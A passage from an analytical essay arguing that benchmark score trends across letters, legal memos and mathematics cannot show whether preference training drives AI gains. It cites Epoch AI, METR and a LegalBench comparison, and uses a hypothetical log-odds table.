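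Investment could also explain the rise in scores on professional work. Epoch AI notes that developers are spending heavily on specialised data, including training environments for particular industries. Such training can raise scores on work that lay raters can't judge, as the results with rubrics suggested, but it may not help in neighbouring professions. On LegalBench, a model called Ling 3.0 Flash scores 79.7%, while Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, apparently a version for finance, scores 68.7%.

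The supply of data and the choice of benchmarks work in the same direction. Mathematics problems with known answers are much easier to collect than careful valuations. METR points out that tasks that are easy to score are also easy to improve through reinforcement learning, and that people may create benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. Progress may therefore be best documented in the subjects where it was always most likely.

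### Why trends can't identify the cause

Because a finished model's score combines the effects of every stage of training, the same trends can arise whether the prediction about preference training is true or false. Suppose the log-odds in three subjects rise each year as follows:

| | Letters | Legal memos | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Preference training's share, if the prediction is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
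| Preference training's share, if the prediction is false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the prediction is true, preference training helps letters three times as much as memos, but other training more than makes up the difference. If it is false, preference training helps all three equally, and something else, such as better pretraining data, adds the remaining 0.2 to letters. Anyone who saw only the totals could not tell these cases apart.

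The totals bear on the third premise only in mathematics and code, where any advantage that preference training gives to work lay raters can judge is too small to detect among the effects of other causes. The premise remains untested for letters and valuations because no public data series tracks the quality of either over several years.
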